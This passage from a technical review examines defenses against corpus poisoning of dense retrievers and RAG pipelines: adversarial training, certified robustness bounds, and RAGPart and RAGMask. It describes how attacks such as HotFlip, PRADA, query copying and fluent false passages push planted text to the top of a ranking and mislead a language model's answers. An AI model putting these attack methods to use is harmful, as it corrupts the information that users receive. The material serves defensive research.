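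Suppose a query has three candidate passages: the true answer, a poisoned passage that currently scores highest, and an unrelated passage. Each passage's share is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all three exponentials. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the share minus 1 for the true passage and the share itself for the other two. The last column shows the scores after one step of size 1, which subtracts each slope from its score.

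| Passage | Score | Share | Change in score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 2.00 | 0.26 | +0.74 | 2.74 |
| Poisoned | 3.00 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 2.29 |
| Unrelated | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The loss falls from 1.35 to 0.53, and the true answer moves into first place. Without the poisoned passage, the loss would have started at 0.13 and the true answer's score would have risen by only 0.12. The model already ranked the true answer well above the unrelated passage, so it had little to learn from that comparison.

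A training step changes the encoder's weights, which changes the scores. The step tends to move the true passage's vector toward the query's vector and the poisoned passage's vector away from it. A poisoned passage aimed at the centroid of a group of queries scores well for many of them, so training on the whole group pushes the passage's vector away from all of them.

An adversarial training step on a poisoned passage lowers the score of that particular text. The queries still have a centroid, and another string may have an embedding close to it. Only experiments can show whether training on some poisoned passages also lowers the scores of others.

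### Perturbing vectors instead of words

The inner search is expensive when it has to produce text. A cheaper method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes the vectors that enter the encoder and never looks for words. If e is the input vector of a token, the perturbed vector is

e′ = e + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to e)

Every component of the input moves up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever raises the loss. The developer then trains the model on the perturbed input. This takes roughly one more forward and backward pass, while crafting a HotFlip passage takes thousands of steps.

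*Adversarial Sampling and Training for Semi-Supervised Information Retrieval* (2018), an early application of adversarial training to search models, explains why such small changes matter. If a network multiplies an input x by weights w, a perturbation η changes the result by w · η, which is the sum of many small contributions. If the weight vector has length 1 and 768 components of equal size, shifting each input component by 0.01 can change the result by 0.01 × √768, or about 0.28, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

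In BERT-based retrievers, FGSM training can improve ranking both on data similar to the training data and on unfamiliar collections, and it helps with misspelled queries. Both dense retrievers and sparse ones, which represent a text by weighted words, benefit. This makes FGSM useful as general training, but a misspelled query is a much milder problem than a passage that an optimizer has built to rank first. The word vectors FGSM perturbs also stay close to the originals and usually match no real token, whereas HotFlip can replace nearly every word of a passage.

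Image researchers discovered that a model trained with FGSM can also suddenly become vulnerable to attacks that take several steps, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) recount in *Make Some Noise* that adding a random perturbation before the FGSM step seemed to cure this, until other researchers found that the failure returned with larger perturbations. HotFlip and GASLITE both take many steps, so a retriever's resistance to single-step perturbations is weak evidence of its resistance to either attack.

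### Rerankers and synonym attacks

Adversarial training has produced the clearest improvements in rerankers. Liu (2025), a survey of robustness in neural search, separates attacks on the first search, which bring a document into the candidate list, from attacks on reranking, which move a document that is already there. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses attacks on reranking. Its method, PIAT, trains models that reorder BM25's top 100 passages. The attacker replaces up to 20 words of a passage with synonyms to raise its rank.

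Their analysis splits a reranker's error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of passages that the model ranks in the wrong position before any attack. Boundary error is the share that it ranks correctly but that an attacker could move to the wrong side of a ranking boundary by swapping in permitted synonyms. Robust error is the sum of the two. If a model misplaces 30 of 100 passages and an attacker could displace 25 of the other 70, the robust error is 55%. Ordinary training lowers only natural error, which explains how a model can rank well and still be easy to manipulate.

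Boundary error is hard to measure directly because nobody has labeled the correct position of most passages. Liu and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed the share of passages whose rank changes under the worst permitted substitution. This upper bound compares the model's ranking before and after the attack, so it requires no labels. They therefore train on

loss = λ × natural loss + (1 − λ) × adversarial loss

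where the natural loss rewards correct rankings and the adversarial loss penalizes differences between the original ranking and the ranking after the attack. They set λ to 0.5 and attacked ten passages for each of 100,000 training queries, about a million altered passages in all.

For the test, they took 1,000 other queries and altered nine lower-ranked passages for each. These are the results for a BERT reranker on MS MARCO, with the version of PIAT that resisted the attack best:

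| Training | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, attacked | Altered passages that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1% |
| Random synonyms added | 0.3705 | 0.3315 | 63.2% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1% |
| PIAT | 0.3892 | 0.3728 | 36.1% |

Of the three defenses, only PIAT did not reduce ranking quality on clean data. It also recovered most of the quality lost to the attack. The last column counts any rise in rank, even from 90th place to 89th, so it is a very different measure from the poison hit rate.

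Training on random synonyms involved no search for harmful words, yet it achieved about four fifths of the reduction that plain adversarial training did. Much of what the reranker learned may have been that swapping synonyms should not change a passage's rank. That would help against a synonym attack but probably not against a passage of garbled text. Liu and colleagues tested only the synonym attack and left other attacks to future work.

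### Making a first-stage retriever attend to the answer

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised dense retrieval with conterfactual contrastive learning*, applied a related idea to the first-stage retrievers DPR and ANCE. They reasoned that a document's score should depend on the part that answers the query. If it does, an attacker who changes other parts gains little.

The method first divides a relevant document into passages and estimates each one's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. In this setting, a passage's Shapley value is the average change in the document's relevance score when that passage is added to different combinations of the others. The passage with the highest value is the key passage.

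The researchers then make altered copies of the document. One lacks a sentence of the key passage, and another lacks the whole key passage. A third has 5% of its words replaced, with the replacements that raise its score most. Added loss terms train the retriever to keep these orders:

original > one sentence missing > key passage missing > unrelated document

original > words replaced > key passage missing

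An altered copy of a relevant document is still partly relevant, so the training teaches the retriever to rank it between the original and an unrelated document instead of treating it as irrelevant.

Retrieval quality on clean data hardly changed. On MS MARCO documents, MRR@10 rose from 0.277 to 0.280 for DPR and from 0.315 to 0.317 for ANCE, and neither increase was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues then ran four attacks that alter documents. Term spamming inserts words from the query, PRADA substitutes words, PAT adds a short trigger text, and MCARA is an attack designed for dense retrievers. The table gives the resulting drop in MRR@10.

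| Training | Term spamming | PRADA | PAT | MCARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 13.5% | 15.8% | 16.9% | 19.2% |
| PIAT | 10.7% | 12.8% | 12.5% | 14.8% |
| Counterfactual training of DPR | 10.1% | 12.3% | 13.7% | 16.1% |

Counterfactual training beat plain adversarial training against all four attacks. PIAT did better against PAT and MCARA, but Chen and colleagues point out that it needs training examples from the specific attack. The comparison does not include an undefended DPR, so it does not show how much any of the defenses helps.

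A separate test, which does include the original model, measures how well a retriever can pick out the key passage within a document. Under MCARA, the original DPR's performance fell by 10.4% and the retrained model's by 8.0%. Under term spamming, the drops were 4.7% and 3.7%. The researchers also added the loss terms separately. Two of these terms use copies with deleted text, and using only one of them made the model less robust. The term with adversarial word replacements improved robustness more than those two together, so exposure to an attack during training seems to account for a good part of the gain.

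These experiments test first-stage retrievers, but the attacker edits existing documents. A poisoner who writes a new passage has no key passage to preserve and can optimize every word. Drops in MRR also don't measure how many queries return a poisoned passage.

### Training on optimized poison

In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li and Lupart (2025) come closest to directly testing whether adversarial training makes a retriever harder to poison. They designed a faster attack and briefly tried using the adversarial passages it produced as training data.

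HotFlip swaps one token at a time. Their attack instead changes the vectors of all the tokens together and then converts the result into text. It starts from a target document that already ranks well, and needs no knowledge of the queries. The retriever encodes the target as one vector per token. A small network shifts these vectors, and a second model, trained to recover words from token vectors, turns the shifted vectors into a new passage. The attack minimizes

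distance from the original vectors − min(difference in words, 5)

so it looks for a passage with different words and nearly the same embedding. The cap of 5 keeps the search from pursuing ever more different words at the expense of a close match.

On SimLM, a dense retriever trained on MS MARCO, the attack's passages reached the top ten for 49.0% of the sampled Natural Questions queries, compared with 77.3% for HotFlip's. Each passage took 128 seconds to make, compared with 588 for HotFlip. The new passages were also far closer to natural text, with an average perplexity of 231 rather than 8,022. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and filters for garbled text often rely on it.

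The attack's speed makes adversarial training more practical. Li and Lupart generated 7,000 adversarial examples, one for each pair of a query and its relevant passage, and trained SimLM further with them as additional wrong answers. Generating that many one after another would take about 233 hours at the attack's average speed on MS MARCO passages, compared with nearly 1,000 hours for HotFlip.

In an experiment that Li and Lupart call preliminary, adversarial training reduced attack success on all six test datasets, by 7.9% on average. This is a relative reduction, so a success rate of 50% would fall to about 46%. Average nDCG@10 rose by 0.002, so the training did not harm retrieval.

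Their definition of success makes the result harder to interpret. They count an attack as successful if the inserted passage outranks the lowest-scoring relevant passage, which is easy when a query has many relevant passages. Before retraining, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time on TREC DL 2019, where each query has about 95 relevant passages. On Quora, with 1.6 per query, it succeeded 4.3% of the time, although the inserted passage reached the top ten for 32.0% of queries. For the retrained model, they give only the change in this success rate, so the effect on the poison hit rate is unknown. They also don't say whether they crafted new passages against the retrained model or reused the old ones.

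The effect may be modest because seven thousand examples are few beside the more than 500,000 training pairs in MS MARCO. More examples might help, since Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* that robustness was more sensitive to the amount of training data than to model size. Another possible reason is that the examples are unusually difficult. Each poisoned passage has almost the same vector as the true one, so moving the query's vector raises or lowers both scores together. The model can separate the two passages only by learning to encode their words differently.

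A third explanation is that Li and Lupart created all the examples before the retraining began. The min-max problem requires the worst passage against the current weights, which change at every step. A passage that was very damaging at the start may be harmless a few hundred steps later, and the model then learns little from it. Generating new passages throughout training would solve this but would multiply the compute required.

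### Training on fluent falsehoods

Optimized text is only one kind of poison. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) retrains a first-stage retriever on false passages written by a language model and adds a filter after retrieval. An unrelated defense has the same name.

For the training data, a language model rewrote true passages in one of three ways. It added invented facts, reversed a factual statement or inserted a faulty chain of reasoning. The researchers then fine-tuned MiniLM on Natural Questions with the loss

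max(0, s(q, a) − s(q, p⁺) + 0.2)

where s is cosine similarity. If the true passage scores 0.80 and the false one 0.75, the loss is 0.15. Once the true passage leads by at least 0.2, the loss is zero and the example has no further effect. Poisoned passages made up 30% of the wrong answers, and randomly chosen genuine passages supplied the rest.

Kumar and colleagues count an attack as successful when a poisoned passage ranks above the true one and also misleads the language model that writes the answer. They calculate the rate only over queries with a poisoned passage among the retrieved candidates. This is closer to answer attack success than to the poison hit rate. The numbers of queries are so small that the percentages convert easily into counts:

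| Share poisoned | Recall@5, before → after training | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.268 → 0.323 | 6.1% (2 of 33) | 9.1% (3 of 33) |
| 10% | 0.259 → 0.319 | 10.1% (7 of 69) | 7.2% (5 of 69) |
| 20% | 0.256 → 0.327 | 2.9% (4 of 139) | 6.5% (9 of 139) |
| 30% | 0.256 → 0.318 | 5.3% (10 of 190) | 6.8% (13 of 190) |

The paper's summary reports that adversarial training reduces attack success, but it did so only at the 10% level, by two queries. At the other three levels, attacks succeeded slightly more often after training. Across all four levels, successful attacks rose from 23 to 30. These results provide no evidence that training helped, though the numbers are too small to show that it made the retriever worse.

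Recall improved more clearly, including on the unpoisoned collection, where it rose from 0.282 to 0.301. Kumar and colleagues warn that the model may partly be remembering the right passages for its training queries, and they haven't established that it works on unseen subjects. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, attack success fell only from 0.8% to 0.7% of 2,481 queries, and recall@5 was about 0.02 with or without the training.

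The researchers conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough and rely on a second layer, a filter, to stop the remaining attacks. For each retrieved passage, the filter generates an answer without that passage and measures how much the answer changes. No attack succeeded in the tests that included the filter.

The retriever may have failed to improve because the task is nearly impossible for it. A passage with one reversed fact has the same subject and almost the same words as the original. To rank it lower, the encoder would need information about which version is true or would have to detect some pattern typical of the model that rewrote it. The researchers also trained a BERT classifier to recognize the false passages from their text, and on Natural Questions it caught only about 23% of them.

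### Testing the retrained model with new attacks

During adversarial training, a retriever can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the poisoned examples from genuine passages. If all the poisoned examples are garbled, it can learn to give garbled text a low score. If a language model wrote them all, it may learn to recognize that model's style. The retriever would then do well against similar passages but gain nothing against an attack that lacks those traces. Liu's survey describes detectors that recognized documents from known attacks with up to 99.5% accuracy but did poorly on unfamiliar attacks. A retriever has a different task from a detector, but adversarial training gives it the same kind of examples.

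Testing a retrained retriever on the old poisoned passages is especially misleading. An attacker optimizes each passage for a specific set of weights, so some of the old passages may fail just because retraining changed the weights. A simple control is to retrain a second copy for the same number of steps on ordinary wrong answers. If the old passages fail against that copy too, their failure can't be attributed to the adversarial examples.

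A test of adversarial training should rerun the attack from scratch on the retrained model. Li and colleagues (2026) tested undefended retrievers in this way, crafting passages against each model and measuring the hit rate on queries the attack had not used. A test of adversarial training should do the same before and after retraining, with as many passages and optimization steps as the original attack had. It should also include an attack that was not used in training.

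Even a new attack can fail merely because retraining has made gradients less useful to HotFlip, while many damaging passages remain for a better optimizer to find. Running Ben-Tov and Sharif's simulated perfect attack before and after retraining would help show whether the embeddings have become harder to exploit or the right words have only become harder to find.

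## Can a ranking be proved robust to altered passages?

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a ranking is robust to every attack in a defined set, including attacks nobody has tried. Rerunning an attack on a retrained model shows only how well that attack works. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CertDR, the first certificate for neural rankers. It covers attackers who replace words in existing documents with synonyms. Neither CertDR nor the few later certificates for search cover corpus poisoning, in which the attacker writes new passages.

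### What the proof promises

Wu and colleagues call a ranked list certified top-K robust if no allowed edit can lift a document from below rank K into the top K. If S(d) is the set of edited versions an attacker could make of document d, the condition is

rank(d′) > K for every d below rank K and every d′ in S(d)

The guarantee covers only the altered versions of d in S(d). CertDR gives each word a list of synonyms, built from a standard set of word vectors, and lets the attacker replace any number of words with synonyms from their lists. The query and the documents already in the top K stay unchanged.

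Nobody can check this condition by trying every edit, because a passage of 58 words, the average in MS MARCO, has about 10³⁵ versions if each word has four options. CertDR instead uses randomized smoothing, a technique from image classification that replaces the ranker with an averaged version whose behavior is easier to bound.

### Averaging over random swaps

CertDR makes many copies of a document, replacing each word with one drawn at random from a short list of its closest synonyms, which can include the word itself. The ranker gives each copy a score between 0 and 1, and CertDR ranks documents by their average scores, called smoothed scores.

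When an attacker changes a word, the list that its random replacements come from also changes, but the old and new lists usually overlap. Suppose the list for "car" is car, auto, vehicle and automobile, and the list for "auto" is auto, car, automobile and motor. They share three of their four words. If an attacker changes "car" to "auto", three quarters of the random copies use the shared words and contribute as much to the average as before. At worst, the remaining quarter go from a score of 0 to 1, so the smoothed score rises by at most 0.25.

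With several words, the overlaps multiply:

smoothed score(d′) ≤ smoothed score(d) + 1 − (o₁ × o₂ × … × o_M)

Here M is the number of words and each o is the smallest overlap between a word's list and the list of any synonym the attacker could choose. Wu and colleagues prove that no one can tighten this bound without knowing more about the ranker.

The following invented example has K = 5. The fifth passage has a smoothed score of 0.90, and three passages rank below it.

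| Rank | Smoothed score | Largest possible rise | Highest score after any allowed edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

No edit brings any of the three up to 0.90, so the top five are safe. But CertDR uses a quicker and stricter test:

score at rank K − score at rank K+1 − largest possible rise of any lower document > 0

In the example, this gives 0.90 − 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.25, so CertDR does not certify the list. The result is negative because CertDR combines the sixth passage's score with the eighth passage's possible rise. Without the eighth passage, the result would be 0.10 and the list would pass. Checking each passage separately would therefore certify some lists that CertDR does not.

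The averages are estimates. Wu and colleagues use 1,000 random copies and allow for an estimation error of 0.086, so a margin of 0.10 is just enough. Each certificate then holds with 95% confidence.

The bound weakens quickly as texts get longer. If every word in a 58-word passage has an overlap of 0.99, the possible rise is 1 − 0.99⁵⁸, or 0.44. If each overlap is 0.95, the possible rise is also about 0.95, which would rule out almost any certificate. MS MARCO's full documents average 1,129 words, and at that length even an overlap of 0.999 per word allows a rise of 0.68. A long document can be certified only if most of its words have no synonyms or have the same synonym lists as their synonyms.

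### How many rankings CertDR certified

Wu and colleagues tested CertDR on 200 queries from each of two MS MARCO collections, one of whole documents and one of passages. A keyword search supplied 100 candidates per query, and the smoothed ranker reordered them. The table gives the share of queries with a certified top K.

| K | BM25, documents | BERT, documents | BM25, passages | BERT, passages |
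|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 15.5% | 12.5% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 13.0% | 4.5% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Even in the best case, about 85% of queries received no certificate. The proof does not cover those queries, though an attacker may still be unable to change their results. The smallest figures mean little, because a 5% error rate would in principle allow up to 10 of 200 lists to pass by mistake.

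The certified share doesn't fall steadily as K grows. For BERT on passages, it was 7.5% at K = 4 but 15.0% at K = 5. The test depends on the gap between the scores of the passages ranked K and K + 1, and the fifth passage can score close to the fourth but well above the sixth.

Smoothing also lowers clean retrieval quality. On MS MARCO documents, it reduced BERT's MRR@10 from 0.4428 to 0.3635, or to 0.2259 if the ranker was not first trained on randomly altered texts.

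Wu and colleagues don't report running times, but the number of copies gives a rough idea of the computation required. An ordinary reranker runs 100 times to score 100 candidates. Averaging over 1,000 copies of each candidate would take 100,000 runs. The certificate needs 1,000 copies only of the documents at ranks K and K+1, which takes 2,000 runs, plus the runs needed to rank the other candidates.

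In a test with PRADA, the word-substitution attack, 96.7% of attacked documents rose in an undefended ranking and 40.0% rose under CertDR. The CertDR figure counts only queries with a certificate. With K = 10 on documents, as in this test, 3.0% of 200 queries had one, so the figure seems to come from six queries. The rises under CertDR don't contradict the proof, because a document can rise from rank 90 to rank 40 without entering the top ten.

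Liu and colleagues compared CertDR with PIAT, the adversarial training method for rerankers. On clean MS MARCO passages, CertDR lowered BERT's MRR@10 from 0.3831 to 0.3202. Under attack, BERT scored 0.3026 with CertDR and 0.3225 with no defense, so by this measure CertDR's loss of quality outweighed its protection. PIAT offers no proof of robustness, but it scored higher than CertDR both with and without the attack.

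### Later certificates

Very few certificates for ranking have followed. In its passage on certified defenses, the survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024) names only CertDR for ranking models. The main later attempt is *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which hides words at random instead of swapping them, so it needs no synonym list and allows for any replacement words the attacker chooses. Like CertDR, it applies to reranking. It also assumes that the attacker can change only a limited number of words in an existing document.

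Smoothing by masking has a simple bound. If an attacker changes R of a passage's T words and each random copy shows only m words, the chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(T−R, m) / C(T, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. All the other copies look the same as before, so the average score can rise by at most Δ. For a 50-word passage with three changed words, Δ is 0.28 if each copy shows five words and 0.98 if it shows 35. Heavy masking gives a stronger guarantee but leaves the ranker little text to judge.

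*RobustMask* reports certifying the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, but its proof contains an error that makes the bound far too small. The proof multiplies Δ by the probability of one particular mask, 1/C(T, m), which Δ already takes into account. For example, suppose a ranker gives 1 to any text containing a certain word and 0 to all others. If an attacker puts that word into a 50-word passage and each masked copy shows five words, a tenth of the copies will contain it and the smoothed score will rise from 0 to 0.1. The printed bound allows a rise of less than one ten-millionth.

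The paper also reduces the bound by a factor estimated from random edits, but an attacker would choose the most damaging ones, so the 58% is not proven.

*RobustMask* looks more promising as an ordinary defense. Masking 60% of words lowered a BERT reranker's MRR@10 on MS MARCO passages only from 0.343 to 0.341. On the TREC DL 2019 benchmark, the same masking cut the success rate of query-insertion attacks from 92.9% to 33.3% and that of PRADA from 78.6% to 33.3%.

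Robustness certificates exist for embedding search with image queries. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) averages the embeddings of many noisy copies of a query image. The margin d is the distance from the query to the nearest wrong item minus the distance to the nearest right one. The nearest item stays right as long as the query's embedding moves by less than d/2, and averaging limits how far a small change to the image can move the embedding. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for matching an image to the closest of a fixed set of texts. Both guarantees cover an altered query and assume that the searched collection does not change.

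No published certificate seems to cover the top K of a dense text retriever. Smoothing would add little computation at search time. Because the dot product is linear, a passage's average score over its random copies equals the query's dot product with the average of the copies' vectors, which an operator could compute in advance and store. The size of the collection makes certification difficult. CertDR's test would succeed only if the score gap between ranks K and K+1 exceeded the largest possible score increase among millions of passages, and neighbors in such a ranking probably have nearly equal scores.

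### From edits to insertions

Certificates of robustness to edits don't apply to inserted passages. CertDR's bound starts with an existing document's score and adds the most that synonym swaps could contribute. An inserted passage has no original version, so there is no earlier score to use in this calculation.

One could treat a new passage as an old one with every word replaced. The replacements would mostly lie outside the synonym lists, so the overlaps would be zero and the score could rise by up to 1. With *RobustMask*'s corrected bound, changing every word also gives Δ = 1. Since scores cannot exceed 1, neither bound rules out the passage reaching first place.

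Image search has the same gap. Suppose the nearest correct item is at distance 0.6 from the query and the nearest wrong one is at 1.0, a margin of 0.4. If an attacker inserts a wrong item at distance 0.1, the margin becomes −0.5 and the search fails, even though the query has not changed.

No unconditional guarantee is possible against an attacker who knows the query. In a retriever that uses cosine similarity and a single encoder, a copy of the query scores 1, so it enters the top K whenever the K-th legitimate passage scores less than 1, which is nearly always.

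CertDR's guarantee also covers only the 100 candidates from the first search, so an attacker could still edit a document outside that list to get it included.

### What a guarantee against poisoning would have to assume

A guarantee against insertions has to limit the attacker in some other way, and the limit must apply to real attackers. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) bounds the number of poisoned passages in the top-k by assuming that the retriever returns them in proportion to their share of the collection. Targeted poisoning violates this assumption. Zou and colleagues added 500 passages to a collection of 2.7 million. Proportional retrieval would place an average of about 0.001 of these passages in the top five, but the actual average was 4.8.

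Sharma (2026) argues in *SMSR* that no fixed filter that uses only a passage's content and the query can guarantee safety, because fluent text exists close to any query. The argument applies only to filters that must admit legitimate passages of the same kind, since a filter that rejected every passage would be safe.

A limit on the number of poisoned passages is more useful. Sharma studies the memory of an AI agent and proposes drawing five of the top 20 entries at random, generating an answer from them, and repeating this five times to take a majority vote. If one of the 20 entries is poisoned, a draw includes it with probability 0.25. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it is

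10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

so the attacker wins the vote at most 10.4% of the time. With two poisoned entries the bound is 40.2%, and with three it is 68.4%. An attacker who can insert ten passages on a topic, as in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, could easily exceed these numbers. *RAGPart & RAGMask* discusses a similar condition on the number of poisoned fragments in a document, but it no longer guarantees robustness once the system selects several documents by majority vote.

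A limit on insertions could also support a guarantee about the poison hit rate when the attacker doesn't know the exact queries. Suppose that for each of two queries the K-th honest passage has a cosine similarity of 0.9, an angle of about 26°. A poisoned passage must lie within 26° of a query to enter its top K. If the queries are 60° apart, no single passage can enter the top K for both, whatever its words. Extending this calculation to a set of queries would give an upper limit on how many of them n poisoned passages could reach.

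An operator can limit how many retrieved passages an attacker controls only by knowing where passages come from. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) proposes capping the number of retrieved passages that come from untrusted sources, but has not built such a system. If the cap were two in ten, an attacker who can write only through untrusted sources would get at most two passages into any result. The cap would not bound the poison hit rate, since every query could still return a poisoned passage. But it would supply the limit required by guarantees on the generated answer, such as those in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) and *PRA-RAG* (2026).

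The labels would have to be reliable, but Karunanidhi cites work by Louck showing that attackers can make untrusted text look trusted by passing it through an agent's own summaries. Restricting untrusted content can also remove the right answer. Karunanidhi tested a strong score penalty on such content in a collection where the evidence came from untrusted sources. The retriever returned none of that evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Limiting the number of places untrusted passages can take would be less severe, but it offers little to an open-web search engine, where nearly every passage comes from a source the operator does not control.

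## Can a retriever be hardened without retraining it?

Many operators download a retriever or pay to use someone else's, and cannot easily retrain it. Three defenses, RAGPart, RAGMask and ProGRank, leave the model's weights unchanged and alter how the system scores passages. All three rely on the assumption that a poisoned passage ranks highly because of a small part of its text or a match that breaks easily. In tests, they sharply reduced how often poisoned passages were retrieved or how often attacks on the answers succeeded, but they often caused the system to miss correct documents or answers.

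### How RAGPart splits and averages a document

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues introduced both methods in *RAGPart & RAGMask*. A piece of a document usually has an embedding close to that of the whole, and RAGPart relies on this similarity. Contriever learns it directly by training on pairs of excerpts, and the researchers found that other dense retrievers behave similarly.

RAGPart works in four steps:

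1. It cuts each document into N fragments and embeds each fragment separately.
2. It averages the vectors of every possible group of k fragments. With N = 5 and k = 3, each document has ten of these averages, called mixes.
3. It builds ten indexes, each holding one mix per document, and searches all ten for every query.
4. It returns the documents that appear in the most result lists.

Because the dot product is linear, a mix's score is the average of its fragments' scores. Suppose the lowest-ranked legitimate document in the results scores 0.6 in every index, and an attacker has altered an unrelated document so that two of its five fragments score 0.9 while the other three still score 0.2.

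| Poisoned fragments in the mix | Number of mixes | Score of the mix | Beats 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | no |
| 1 | 6 | 0.43 | no |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | yes |

The poisoned document gets into three of the ten lists. The honest document appears in the other seven and wins the vote.

RAGPart embeds three fragments separately and then averages the embeddings, which limits each fragment to a third of the average. A simpler design would join the text of the fragments and then embed the result. But optimized words can dominate the embedding of any text that contains them, so one poisoned fragment might be enough to raise the combined text's similarity to the query.

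### When the vote protects the results

Pathmanathan and colleagues turn this argument into a condition. Call a mix tainted if the poison can carry it into the results, and let x be the number of tainted mixes. In the worst case, a single poisoned document takes the last honest document's place in x lists. The honest document keeps its place in the rest, so it wins the vote if

x < ½ × C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of mixes. With n poisoned fragments, the two designs give

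joined text: x = C(N, k) − C(N−n, k)

RAGPart: x = C(N, k) − C(N−n, k) − n × C(N−n, k−1)

The first formula counts every mix with at least one poisoned fragment. The second counts only mixes with at least two. For N = 5, k = 3 and two poisoned fragments:

joined text: 10 − 1 = 9

RAGPart: 10 − 1 − 2 × 3 = 3

The limit is 5, so RAGPart meets the condition but the joined-text design does not. With two poisoned fragments and k = 3, the joined-text design would need at least eleven fragments per document to meet it.

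RAGPart's figure of 3 tainted mixes holds only if one poisoned fragment in a mix does no harm. Without that assumption, RAGPart has nine tainted mixes too. For k = 1, the formula absurdly counts no tainted mixes, even though a poisoned fragment then has nothing to dilute it.

In the example above, the assumption holds because 0.43 is below 0.6. A single poisoned fragment would be enough if it scored above 1.4, since (1.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.6. Such a score is possible only with a dot product and a long vector. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that such long vectors are hard to produce and that an operator could detect them. They are right about detection, but Li and colleagues measured poisoned vectors five times the ordinary length on Contriever, so long vectors are not always hard to produce. The assumption is also weaker for documents that are already on topic. If the other fragments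 score 0.5 instead of 0.2, the poisoned one only has to score above 0.8.

An attacker who writes the whole document can poison more than two fragments. If three are poisoned, 7 of RAGPart's 10 mixes are tainted and it fails the condition. Adding more poisoned documents has a similar effect. If two poisoned documents each take three different lists, the honest document is left in four lists and still wins. With three such documents, it is left in only one list and loses.

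### How RAGMask removes suspicious text

RAGMask works on a shortlist for each query. It retrieves more candidates than it needs, divides each into stretches of m tokens, and masks one stretch at a time. After each mask it measures the candidate's similarity to the query again. It discards the stretch if

similarity before masking − similarity after masking ≥ δ

where δ is a threshold that the operator sets. RAGMask then embeds what is left of each candidate, ranks the candidates again and returns the best.

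If an attacker has pasted a copy of the query into an unrelated document, masking the copy should sharply reduce the document's similarity to the query, because the remaining text is about something else. A legitimate passage about the query's subject probably mentions it in several places, so masking one stretch should reduce its similarity less.

RAGMask adds work at search time. For 20 candidates of 100 tokens each, with m = 10, it runs the encoder 200 times on masked versions and 20 more times on the shortened ones. RAGPart does most of its computation in advance, when it embeds the fragments, but then has to search ten times as many vectors.

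### What the two defenses achieved

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested 512 queries on Natural Questions and on FiQA, a much smaller collection of about 58,000 documents. For each query, they chose three unrelated documents and tried to get them retrieved, much as a seller might push a product into searches for something else. The researchers say neither defense can reliably stop a different attack, in which the passage is a fluent false answer to the query.

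RAGPart and RAGMask were tested against four attacks. Two are versions of HotFlip, one that puts its optimized tokens in one place and one that scatters them through the document. The third copies the query into the document, and the fourth, AdvRAGgen, uses a trained language model to paraphrase the document. The retrievers were Contriever, ANCE, Multilingual E5 and GTE Large. The table gives the poison hit rate, averaged over the retrievers, for RAGPart with N = 5 and k = 3 and for RAGMask with m = 10.

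| Attack | Natural Questions, no defense | RAGPart | RAGMask | FiQA, no defense | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 44.0% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 53.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| HotFlip, scattered | 40.3% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 53.3% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Query copied | 70.5% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| AdvRAGgen | 80.3% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 89.5% | 8.8% | 6.0% |

No combination of retriever and attack exceeded 14% under RAGPart or 9% under RAGMask. The experiments poisoned three documents per query, which is too many to meet RAGPart's condition if each document has two poisoned fragments. RAGPart therefore did better than its condition implies.

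HotFlip was weak in these tests because it was limited to 30 steps. In a smaller experiment with Multilingual E5 on Natural Questions, raising the limit to 100 steps increased the undefended hit rate from 16% to 90%. The rate was still at most 2% with RAGPart and 6% with RAGMask. This is evidence that the defenses can withstand a stronger optimizer, but the optimizer was still targeting the undefended retriever.

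Both defenses also made the retriever miss many relevant documents when there was no poison. The next table shows clean success, the share of queries for which the retriever returned at least one relevant document.

| Retriever | Natural Questions, no defense | RAGPart | RAGMask | FiQA, no defense | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 58% | 36% | 41% |
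| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 33% | 17% | 20% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 79% | 60% | 67% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 64% | 43% | 47% |

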